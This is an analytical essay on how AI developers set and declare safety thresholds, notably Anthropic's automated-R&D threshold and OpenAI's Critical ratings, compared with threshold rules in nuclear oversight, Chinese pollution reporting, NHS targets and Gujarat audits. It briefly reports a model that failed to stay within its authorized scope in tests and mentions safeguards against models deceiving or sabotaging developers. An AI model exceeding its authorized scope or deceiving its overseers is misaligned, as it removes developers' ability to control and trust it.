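Here r is the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, b is the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and f is the fastest "extended" pace it has seen without such help. Gains multiply, so doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, if computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it would be 81-fold.

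The policy defines f as the fastest "extended" rate, though commentators sometimes write "sustained". A footnote defines "extended" as progress over at least three model generations. Suppose that, before AI helped much, four successive generations of equal length improved at 10, 18, 11 and 13 points a year on some index. Doubling the fastest single generation's rate would put the threshold at 36 points a year. Doubling the fastest three-generation average, which is 14, puts it at 28. The footnote therefore makes the threshold easier to reach, because one unusually fast generation can't set it alone.

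The threshold sets no similar minimum for how long the new pace must last. Anthropic could declare the threshold met after one fast release, wait for several, or act on a forecast before any occur. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration. Two careful people could apply these criteria to the same data and conclude that the threshold was met on dates many months apart.

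Anthropic has clarified the wording twice. Version 3.1 specified that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, not that researchers must become twice as productive. Version 3.4 ruled out cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10, the threshold is not met, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been. Anthropic's reason is that progress in that case may continue at its current rate, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

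Version 3.4 took effect a week before 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-credited to a bot, says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. The public statement was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the company was within 2% of the threshold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. It also reported that most of the relevant researchers, both its own and Anthropic's, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

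METR's own estimate also leaves open whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate, as measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her colleagues at METR did the study, but she was writing in a personal capacity.

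Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, but on different grounds. Zinner traces the change through successive versions of the prospectus for its planned public share offering. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

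There is a good reason for the policy to allow this. Benchmark scores come out after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will act late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

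Some of the policy's duties apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. One is a mandatory outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have crossed the threshold, although the assessment is uncertain. On a literal reading, the declaration means that the company has met the threshold, but it may not have a model that triggers the review. The conditional promise to delay is broader, because it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

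Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article relaying the Financial Times, reports that the company announced it had activated part of the policy just before its shares began trading. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic is considering updating the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

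### Thresholds that developers declared crossed

Developers sometimes declare that a model has met their own threshold instead of moving the threshold. Anthropic's declaration in November is one of several examples, and it came at a bad time because the company was about to sell shares. Securities law may have encouraged candour, since a company that misleads investors about a known risk can face lawsuits. But Anthropic could have described the risk without declaring that the model had met its threshold.

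Developers have also acted before they were sure that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It said in both cases that it lacked definitive evidence. A precautionary rating removes much of the benefit of a low score, because the developer accepts the safeguards while the result is still in doubt. Such a rating is easier to give when the safeguards are ready, as Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were before it released Opus 4.

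A Critical rating is a harder test of whether a company will follow its framework. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to stop further development of a model rated Critical, the highest rating, until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI itself decides what meets that standard. On 1 September 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions on its most powerful hacking abilities.

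OpenAI gave up more with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The problem concerned the model's behavior, so a company determined to release it could have argued that no capability threshold prevented it from doing so.

On 30 November, Anthropic went further when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had made it explicit in version 3.1 that it could pause even when no commitment required it to. The pause is strong evidence against the idea that the company will always put sales first. But pausing public releases doesn't by itself address the danger behind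 the research threshold, because the models that METR found to be speeding up Anthropic's work were unreleased ones that its staff used internally.

These cases show that developers sometimes follow or exceed their own rules even when doing so is a real burden. They can't show how often a developer has instead decided that a model is just below a threshold, because a company that decides this has nothing to announce.

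### Were the early thresholds only guesses?

The best defence of this rewriting is that nobody in 2023 knew where the thresholds should go. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company explained that it had set the threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that the abilities it had described did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. Keeping the old rule would have required safeguards that the company no longer thought necessary.

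The same applies to safeguards. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", since attacks and defences both change. It now prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low. But people can disagree about whether an argument is strong, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is.

If early thresholds were honest guesses, some should have turned out too loose and others too strict, so corrections should go in both directions. Anthropic has made both kinds of change. It has added thresholds for AI research and for state weapons programs, given the Trust more power over outside reviews and promised to disclose redactions. It has also loosened the testing interval, the buffer, the rule on insiders and the promise to pause, and dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before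 reaching it. Most of the stricter changes concern procedures or abilities that models did not yet have, while the looser ones mostly concern requirements that Anthropic already had to meet or would soon have to.

We would expect that pattern from a company escaping its commitments as they begin to bind, but also from an honest one, because people tend to discover that a rule is unworkable when they first have to apply it. The published reasons fit the innocent explanation reasonably well for the testing interval and the replication threshold, but less well for the insider exclusion, where the argument did not rest on anything that Anthropic said it had newly learned. For the promise to pause, Anthropic claims that it can't reasonably adopt the original safeguards alone, not that they were unnecessary. That is a reason to coordinate with rivals, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

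None of this establishes intent. A developer could make its revisions easier to trust by publishing each model's result under both the old and new wording, so that readers could see whether the change affected the result.

### What California requires when a framework changes

SB 53 has covered these revisions since 1 January 2026. A large developer must review its published framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It must also follow its published framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

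This makes silent changes riskier, but a developer can still weaken its thresholds. No official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The developer is also the first to decide whether a change is "material", and Anthropic described both the insider exclusion and the April 2026 revision as minor. A developer can also release a model before explaining the change. If the law had applied to the insider exclusion, Anthropic could have waited until 13 June 2025 to justify it, 22 days after releasing Opus 4. Anthropic's own policy, however, requires it to publish changes by the date they take effect, and it does so.

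The law may not cover every document that people call a safety framework. Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a statutory one, and that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Changing the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy therefore doesn't necessarily change the document that California can enforce.

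The threat of fines for breaking specific promises also gives developers a reason to make vague promises or set public goals instead. Anthropic moved from commitments towards goals eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition as its reason, and no evidence shows that the law influenced the change.

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first prominent dispute over whether a developer had followed its own framework under the new law, SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. If the allegation was right, OpenAI had also broken the law.

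OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals over long periods without supervision. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, which left the dispute without a public ruling.

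The disagreement is about whether the rule had one condition or two. The Midas Project thought the High rating was enough, and OpenAI had assigned that rating itself as a precaution. OpenAI thought the rule also required a judgment about autonomy, which OpenAI made too. Both sides may be sincere, and the dispute doesn't show that OpenAI left the wording unclear on purpose. But if a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favor after rating a model, the public can't tell from the rating alone which safeguards will follow. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by rewriting the sentence. If the change was material, OpenAI would have 30 days under SB 53 to explain it, and the new wording would apply only to later releases.

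## What have threshold rules done in nuclear power, air quality and health care?

AI's threshold rules are only a few years old, and developers have published few results under them for outsiders to compare. American nuclear plants, Chinese cities, and English hospitals and ambulance services operated under similar rules for much longer. In all three fields, the organizations being judged also recorded most of the numbers.

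### How the US counts trouble at reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. It is the closest existing model for a rule that steps up oversight as problems accumulate. The previous scheme graded each reactor about once every two years, and critics found the grades inconsistent and subjective. Now each reactor gets a color every three months on a set of performance indicators, which numbered 17 when the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* described the scheme. Inspectors rate the problems they find on the same color scale.

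One indicator counts unplanned scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of a running reactor:

rate = (scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) / (hours the reactor ran in those quarters)

A reactor that runs 80% of the time runs for about 7,000 hours a year, so the result is roughly a yearly rate. The bands for this indicator come from the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024):

| Color | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Typical added risk of damage to the reactor core |
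|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or fewer | Within the normal range |
| White | More than 3.0 | Up to 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Yellow | More than 6.0 | Up to 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Red | More than 25.0 | More than 1 in 10,000 a year |

The NRC took the highest value each plant had recorded and set the line between Green and White so that about 95% of plants stayed in Green. For the two higher lines, analysts used computer models of reactor accidents to find the scram rate that would add the stated risk. They couldn't do this for every indicator, and some have no Yellow or Red band.

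The NRC tested the indicators on 17 reactors it had already rated. The indicators separated the best reactors from the worst but did less well with the average ones. Some of the worst had design faults that no indicator measured, so the NRC kept routine inspections to cover what the indicators miss.

The NRC decides how closely to watch a plant by using a table called the Action Matrix, which combines the colors from the indicators and inspections. Until 2026, one or two White results in the same broad area, such as reactor safety, put a plant in Column 2 and brought an extra inspection. Three White results, or one Yellow, put it in Column 3, for "degraded performance". This brought a larger inspection, and the NRC independently judged whether a weak safety culture had contributed. Several Yellows or one Red led to Column 4. The three-White threshold for Column 3 was the count formula from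 the first section with k = 3.

### Waiting out the 72 hours

Another indicator counts unplanned changes of more than 20% in a reactor's power, excluding scrams. It turns White above 6 per 7,000 hours. With some exceptions, a change is unplanned if operators start it less than 72 hours after discovering the problem that required it. If they discover a failing pump at noon on Monday, the resulting power reduction counts if they start it on Thursday morning but not if they wait until that afternoon.

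The rules for counting are in the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, produces jointly with the NRC. According to the guideline, staff typically need about 72 hours to assess a problem and to prepare and approve a repair. The 72-hour limit is meant to separate orderly repairs from forced ones, but it applies regardless of "the extent of the planning". A crew that plans carefully and acts after 50 hours therefore adds one to the count, which it could have avoided by waiting until hour 73, even with no planning.

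One event can change a reactor's color. In the guideline's worked example, a reactor has eight unplanned power changes in 8,183 hours of operation. Its rate is 6.8, which is White. If operators had started one of the eight after the 72 hours, the rate would have been 5.99, which rounds to 6.0 and is Green.

There seems to be no documented case of a plant delaying a power change to avoid a count. That motive would also be hard to prove, because a plant sells more electricity by staying at full power. Operators may also wait because a rushed repair can cause other problems. For some faults, the plant's operating rules limit how long they can wait.

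The discovery date matters here as it does under SB 53, but a nuclear plant benefits from an early date instead of a late one, because the 72 hours run out sooner. The guideline therefore requires objective evidence of when staff discovered the problem, such as logs or meeting minutes. NRC (2024) tells its inspectors to verify from the plant's documents that the plant counted power changes correctly. The agency bases at least two inspectors at each site.

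Even so, plants and inspectors disagree about what counts. In one case recorded by NRC (2013), operators interrupted a planned adjustment of the control rods and started a rapid power reduction. The adjustment was exempt, but it was unclear whether the interruption was too. The NRC explains that plants can submit such questions to a formal process and that later editions of the guideline incorporate the answers. The guideline also has rules for grouping events. If an operator opens a breaker by mistake and power falls by more than 20%, then closes it without following a procedure and power jumps back, the plant has to count two events because the operator made two errors.

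The NRC has dealt more openly with a different kind of avoidance. Operators can scram a reactor by hand when something goes wrong, and those scrams count too. Some industry representatives warned that an operator might hesitate to scram a reactor if that could turn an indicator White. Such hesitation could be dangerous, which would make it worse than a false number. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months but kept the original, because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams and fixing it would have made it more complicated. The NRC's account gives no example of an operator who hesitated.

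### Practising for the test

The regulator considered in advance how plants might game the emergency-drill indicator. Plants must get at least 90% of certain emergency tasks right, such as classifying an accident and notifying the authorities. A plant at 88% after 100 attempts could raise its score by holding more drills. If its staff got the next 25 attempts right, it would reach 113 out of 125, or just over 90%.

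NRC staff discussed limiting how many drill attempts could count, but decided against it. Extra drills make people better at handling emergencies, which was the aim, so the easiest way to improve the score also reduced the risk.

They were more concerned that a plant could use the same few people every year and coach them through "dress rehearsals" before the drill that counted. The NRC therefore added a second indicator, which requires at least 80% of key emergency staff to take part in drills. A drill counts toward participation only if its results also count toward the success rate, so a plant would find it hard to satisfy both indicators with one well-rehearsed team.

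### The count that nobody reached

The NRC has dropped the three-White rule. Its staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) proposed that White results should no longer add up to Column 3. Congress and President Trump had told the agency to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order called for less "unnecessary" burden. The commissioners approved the change on 26 January 2026 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). A Yellow result still leads to Column 3, and the NRC can depart from the matrix when it thinks a plant needs more attention.

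The staff's main evidence was that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated White results since 2015. They concluded that ending the rule would probably change little, though they acknowledged that a plant with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 for too long. Commissioner Crowell voted against the change. He wrote in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that if no plant had reached the threshold, the program "may be working as intended".

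If no plant reaches a threshold, plants may have become safer, the threat of inspection may have kept them careful, or they may have found ways to avoid White results. The best evidence for real improvement comes from the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Over about 25 years, the yearly number of "precursor" events, which are faults or upsets that could have led to an accident, fell by about 60%, while the NRC's criteria for them stayed much the same. Since 2020, scrams have averaged about half their rate in the scheme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.

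Findings worse than Green fell even further, by about 70% after 2014, but that figure is weaker evidence because the NRC had also revised some of its security thresholds. None of these figures shows how much of the improvement the oversight scheme caused, because plants also modified their equipment.

In the same decision, the commissioners agreed to stop counting White inspection findings that a plant identifies itself, though inspectors will still check the repair. The staff estimated that the exemption would have applied to about 20% of White findings over the previous ten years. It gives plants a reason to look for problems. AI developers lack that reason when every incident they find adds to their count. But plants may now argue over who found a problem first, and the staff warned that the exemption could hide a decline in safety.

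The scheme's rule on repeated causes gives the clearest evidence of how much a count threshold matters. Inspectors label many findings with one of 23 underlying causes, such as a particular kind of human error. If enough findings at a plant share a cause within 12 months, the NRC identifies a "theme". In 2015 it raised the threshold from four findings to six. Over about the next ten years, plants reached the new threshold for a single cause only six times. Under the old threshold, the same data would have produced 89 themes, though half of those would have lasted for only one assessment period.

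The staff also reported that inspectors and plants put more work into choosing the right label as a plant approached the threshold. Many events have several causes, so the choice can be subjective. A plant with ten findings might have a theme if all ten carry the same label, but not if five carry a different one. A biased choice would therefore matter most near the threshold, though the extra work doesn't show that anyone chose a wrong label.

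The themes were useful as a warning: according to a 2020 NRC review, plants that reached a threshold were at least twice as likely as others to show declining performance later. The commissioners have now replaced the 23 labels with three broad ones, which leaves less room to spread findings across categories. They have also asked the staff to reconsider the threshold.

On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for further cuts to its routine inspection program. Together with other changes, some of them still proposals, these cuts would reduce inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). At a typical site with two reactors, inspection hours would fall from 2,012 to about 1,250 a year.

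The NRC has also changed how inspectors decide which problems to record (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). A fall in recorded findings after 2026 will be hard to interpret because inspectors will spend fewer hours inspecting and use different criteria. The NRC plans to assess the combined effect of its changes by December 2028.

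Outside critics have worried more about losing inspections than about plants gaming the indicators. David Lochbaum, then director of the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety project, called the scheme one of the NRC's greatest safety achievements. But in *Reactor Oversight Process* (2017), he also insisted that the NRC must not hand its engineering inspections over to the industry.

### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

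Chinese cities had more freedom to produce a favorable number. From 2000, China published a daily air pollution index for its major cities, using figures the cities reported themselves. A day with an index of 100 or less was a "blue sky" day. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* explains that from 2003 a city needed at least 80% of the days in a year to be blue sky days to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 at least 85%. The index also affected how the government evaluated local officials.

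The rule had two thresholds. A day counted as a blue-sky day only if its index was 100 or lower, so a day at 101 didn't count, though its air was barely dirtier. In a 365-day year, the city needed 292 blue-sky days at first and 311 later. Under the earlier rule, a city with 290 could qualify by lowering the reported index by a point or two on two borderline days.

Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of this in daily data from 2001 to 2010. Their test relies on the fact that weather and traffic don't respond to the number 100. On a chart of how often each pollution level occurs, honest readings should therefore change smoothly around the cut-off:

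jump at the cut-off = (frequency just below) − (frequency just above)

If no one has manipulated the data, the jump should be close to zero, apart from chance. A large positive jump means bunching, with too many days just clean enough to meet the limit and too few just over it. Ghanem and Zhang found suspicious jumps in the readings for PM10, a type of fine dust, in about half of the cities.

Bunching can occur even when every reading is accurate. A city that expected an index of 103 could close factories for the day and bring it down to 99. Ghanem and Zhang compared similar days to find the conditions under which odd readings occurred. The suspicious reports tended to fall on days when a false figure would be hardest to notice. A city that was cleaning its air would have no reason to choose those days, so this suggests manipulation. But the method relies on patterns across many days, so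 it can't prove that a particular reading was false.

In *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, other researchers found much the same pattern across 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009, with a significant jump at an index of 100. The jump was larger after 2003, when the award first depended on the number of blue-sky days. This timing suggests the award influenced the reports.

In an extreme case, Chengdu had 52 days just under the pollution cut-off in 2007 and none just over, according to the environmental consultant Steven Andrews, whose work TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* describes. If a borderline day were equally likely to fall on either side, the odds of that result would be about 1 in 4.5 quadrillion. The true odds are not quite as low, because pollution on one day resembles pollution on the next. But closing factories controls pollution too imprecisely to explain 52 days just under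 the cut-off and none just over.

The amount of manipulation was smaller than these odds might suggest. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated it for 111 cities. For Beijing, the paper attributed between 4% and 16.8% of each year's reported blue-sky days to manipulation, which would be 11 to 47 days in a year with 280. Most of the clean days were probably real, but the false ones could decide whether a city met its target. China later brought in automated monitors, so local officials no longer controlled the readings.

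### Ambulances and emergency departments in England

Targets in the English health service produced both gaming and real improvement. The government introduced standards for hospital waits and ambulance response times in 1991. Enforcement became much tougher in 2001, when each hospital or ambulance organization began to receive a public rating of zero to three stars that depended heavily on a few key targets. Ambulances had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and emergency departments had to deal with nearly all patients within four hours.

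Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe this system as government by "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning. They argue that it depends on assuming that the part of a service that officials measure can stand for the whole, and that errors and gaming don't matter much.

The records gave reason to doubt the second assumption. Ambulance journeys vary with distance and traffic, so the number of arrivals should change gradually from one minute to the next. But in some services, recorded times clustered just inside the eight-minute limit. A service could benefit by changing only a few records. Suppose it reaches 720 of 1,000 urgent calls within eight minutes and another 60 during the ninth. If staff record 30 of those 60 arrivals as a minute earlier, the service meets its 75% target without any patient getting help sooner.

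An ambulance service could also gain time by reclassifying calls. Emergencies that were serious but not immediately life-threatening had a limit of 19 minutes, so moving a call to that category gave the crew 11 more minutes. The service classified calls itself, often with little information, just as an AI developer classifies its own incidents.

Times also bunched at the four-hour limit in emergency departments, but that pattern is harder to interpret. An ambulance crew can't do much to arrive at exactly seven minutes and 59 seconds, but hospital staff can see that a patient has been waiting for three hours and 50 minutes and hurry to treat or admit him. The recorded time may be true, and that patient does get faster care. But the staff may have left a sicker patient waiting because she arrived only an hour ago and her deadline was further away.

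The Welsh health service had similar funding and goals to England's but did not publish star ratings. By 2002, hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to an account by LSE, a London university, of research by its own professor Gwyn Bevan. LSE also reports that English hospitals and ambulance services appeared to have gamed their ratings.

The comparison uses reported waits, so gaming could explain part of the gap. But moving borderline cases to the right side of a limit changes only the times near that limit, so it can't easily explain a general fall in waiting times. In a later debate, James Gubb argued that targets had distracted attention from deeper problems in patient care. Bevan (2009) answered in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that they had brought real improvements.

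The government published the last star ratings in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). Bevan and Hood's other paper examines whether audits were then good enough to catch gaming. Gaming was a reason to check the figures more carefully, but the Welsh result made it hard to argue that England would have done better without any pressure.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

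AI developers have much the same control over their own numbers as these organizations had, so it is reasonable to expect some to use it when a result is close to a threshold. The older cases don't show that any developer has done so, or how common it will be.

Researchers would also find it much harder to catch AI developers, who may have only a few test results a year that are close to a threshold. Ghanem and Zhang had ten years of daily readings from many cities. If four borderline results all fall just below a threshold, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 16, which is too weak a basis for accusing the developer. The statistical test works better on measurements that developers record many times, such as the delay between discovering and reporting each minor incident.

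The small number of AI developers also makes it hard to set a threshold from past performance. The NRC could choose a level that about 95% of plants had stayed within. METR's comparison of AI safety policies in December 2025 covered twelve developers, and 5% of twelve is less than one company. One careless or very open developer could change what looked normal.

AI models also change too quickly for the NRC's method. The agency based its threshold for unplanned power changes on data from 1995 to 1997, lowered it in 2000, and still used the lower threshold in 2025. It could keep the threshold that long because reactors run for decades. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November, so a count over four quarters would combine incidents from models with very different abilities. A developer might replace a model before a regulator had enough data to set a threshold for it.

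AI use is also growing, so a raw count of incidents can mislead. If a developer's agents do three times as much work and cause half as many incidents per task, the total still rises by 50%. The NRC avoids this problem by dividing its counts by the hours a reactor has run. A regulator could divide AI incidents by the number of tasks, but a developer could then lower its rate by running millions of trivial tasks. This would not make its models safer, though extra drills at a nuclear plant do at least train the emergency staff.

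Finally, a scram is a distinct physical event, and outsiders can notice when a power station's output drops. Even so, the nuclear industry needs pages of definitions and a formal process to agree on what to count. AI incidents are much less uniform, as the 20 visa applications from one Anthropic model showed, and outsiders often have no independent record of them. The NRC can also estimate how much a given scram rate adds to the risk of core damage. There is no comparable way to estimate risk from AI incident counts, so a regulator that set its threshold at three incidents couldn't say how much more dangerous a developer with three was than a developer with two.

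## Does independent measurement prevent gaming?

A regulator that distrusts a developer's numbers can look for patterns that honest measurement would rarely produce, or it can have someone else take the measurements. Looking for patterns is cheaper, but AI developers produce so few results that this method would often miss gaming. Two studies of pollution found that changing who took the measurements made the reports much more truthful. One found that hiring an outside firm isn't enough to make a measurement independent.

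### Patterns in the reported numbers

Suppose that 10% of honest test results fall in a narrow band just below a threshold. An analyst has twelve results from one developer and treats four or more in that band as suspicious. If the results are independent of one another, the chance that an honest developer looks suspicious is

P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − sum over k from 0 to 3 of C(12, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(12 − k) ≈ 0.026

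Another developer games its tests, so 25% of its results fall in the band. Replacing 0.1 and 0.9 in the formula with 0.25 and 0.75 gives about a 0.35 chance of detection, so the analyst would miss this developer about two times in three.

Lowering the cut-off from four results to three would catch the gaming developer 61% of the time, but it would also flag about 11% of honest developers. With 50 results and a cut-off of ten, the analyst would catch the gaming developer about 84% of the time and flag only about 2.5% of honest ones. But a developer that reports twelve results a year would need more than four years to produce 50, and it would replace its models many times in that period.

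The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of companies the analyst checks. With the original cut-off of four, checking twelve honest developers would produce at least one false alarm about 27% of the time. Nobody knows how often honest AI test results fall just below the threshold. Some should, because a developer whose models improve steadily has to pass through that band on the way up.

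A long gap between an incident and its report is easier to spot, because checking for one requires only the two dates. But the gap alone isn't enough to distinguish slow detection from deliberate delay, as the Medicare breach in Australia showed.

A developer that reports several incidents but hardly any near misses also deserves a closer look. If one dangerous event in ten causes harm, a developer with three harmful incidents would have had about 27 near misses on average. If it reports none, its staff may be overlooking them or filing them as routine faults. An analyst can make this comparison only if developers have to report near misses, a requirement GovAI recommends.

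All these patterns have innocent explanations that the reported numbers can't rule out. Someone with no stake in the result can rule out some of them by measuring the same thing separately.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on outside auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, including air and water pollution readings. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000.

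Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of being paid by the plant.
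- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants that stayed under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The colleges found that 59% of the plants were above it.

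The false readings clustered just below the limit. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old: plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New: random assignment, central payment, repeat checks | 39% | 14% |

The colleges' repeat readings showed that real pollution didn't cluster near the limit. Without them, the bunching in the original readings might have been because plants ran their filters just hard enough to comply, or because the state set the limit where most plants could reach it.

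Across all pollutants, about 10% of the repeat readings under the old system fell in the band just below the limit, compared with about 37% of the auditors' readings. The 10% happens to match the honest rate in the invented example above. Even with cheating on Gujarat's scale, an analyst who had twelve independent readings and raised the alarm when four or more fell in that band would have detected the cheating only 70% of the time.

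Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

The plants' pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with plants under the old rules, mostly through cleaner waste water and mostly at the dirtiest plants. But the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Those plants had a strong reason to clean up, but a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to, even with an honest auditor.

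The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, though the researchers hadn't randomized that comparison. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because repeat checks do little if plants can still hire whoever is known for leniency, and central payment does little if plants can still shop for a favorable report. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

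### Repeating an AI test

The repeat checks in Gujarat worked partly because each auditor took many readings. If an auditor falsified n readings and the colleges repeated a random fifth of all readings, the chance that they repeated at least one false reading was

1 − 0.8^n

A regulator that repeats a random fifth of tests has about an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten false readings, but only a 20% chance of catching a single false reading. An AI developer with two or three important test results a year could falsify just one of them, and the regulator would usually miss it. However, with so few tests, the regulator could try to repeat them all.

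In one respect, AI tests are also easier to repeat than smoke measurements, because a saved model stays the same while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. In the invented test with 40 hacking tasks, the developer's weak elicitation might give its model a success rate of 45%, while an outside tester gets 55% from the same model. On one run each, the outside tester would record four more solved tasks on average, but the standard deviation of the gap is about 4.5 tasks, so luck could easily hide or produce a gap of that size. If each side averages ten runs, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 tasks, and a gap of four becomes hard to attribute to chance.

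If an outside evaluator got a higher score than the developer did, that would show that the developer's score was too low, but not why. The evaluator may be better at eliciting the model's capabilities. The comparison also works only if the developer keeps the exact version of the model it tested, along with the prompts and tools it used.

### Machines in place of officials

China replaced its cities' self-reported air readings with automated monitors, so the people whose careers depended on the readings no longer took them. Cities switched on different dates.

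Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after a switch to a new monitor. Reported levels of PM10 dust rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Actual pollution is unlikely to jump on the day a city gets a new monitor, so most of the increase probably reflects earlier underreporting. People also began searching online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false figures had left them less protected. Underreporting had been worse in poorer cities and in more polluted ones, according to their working paper.

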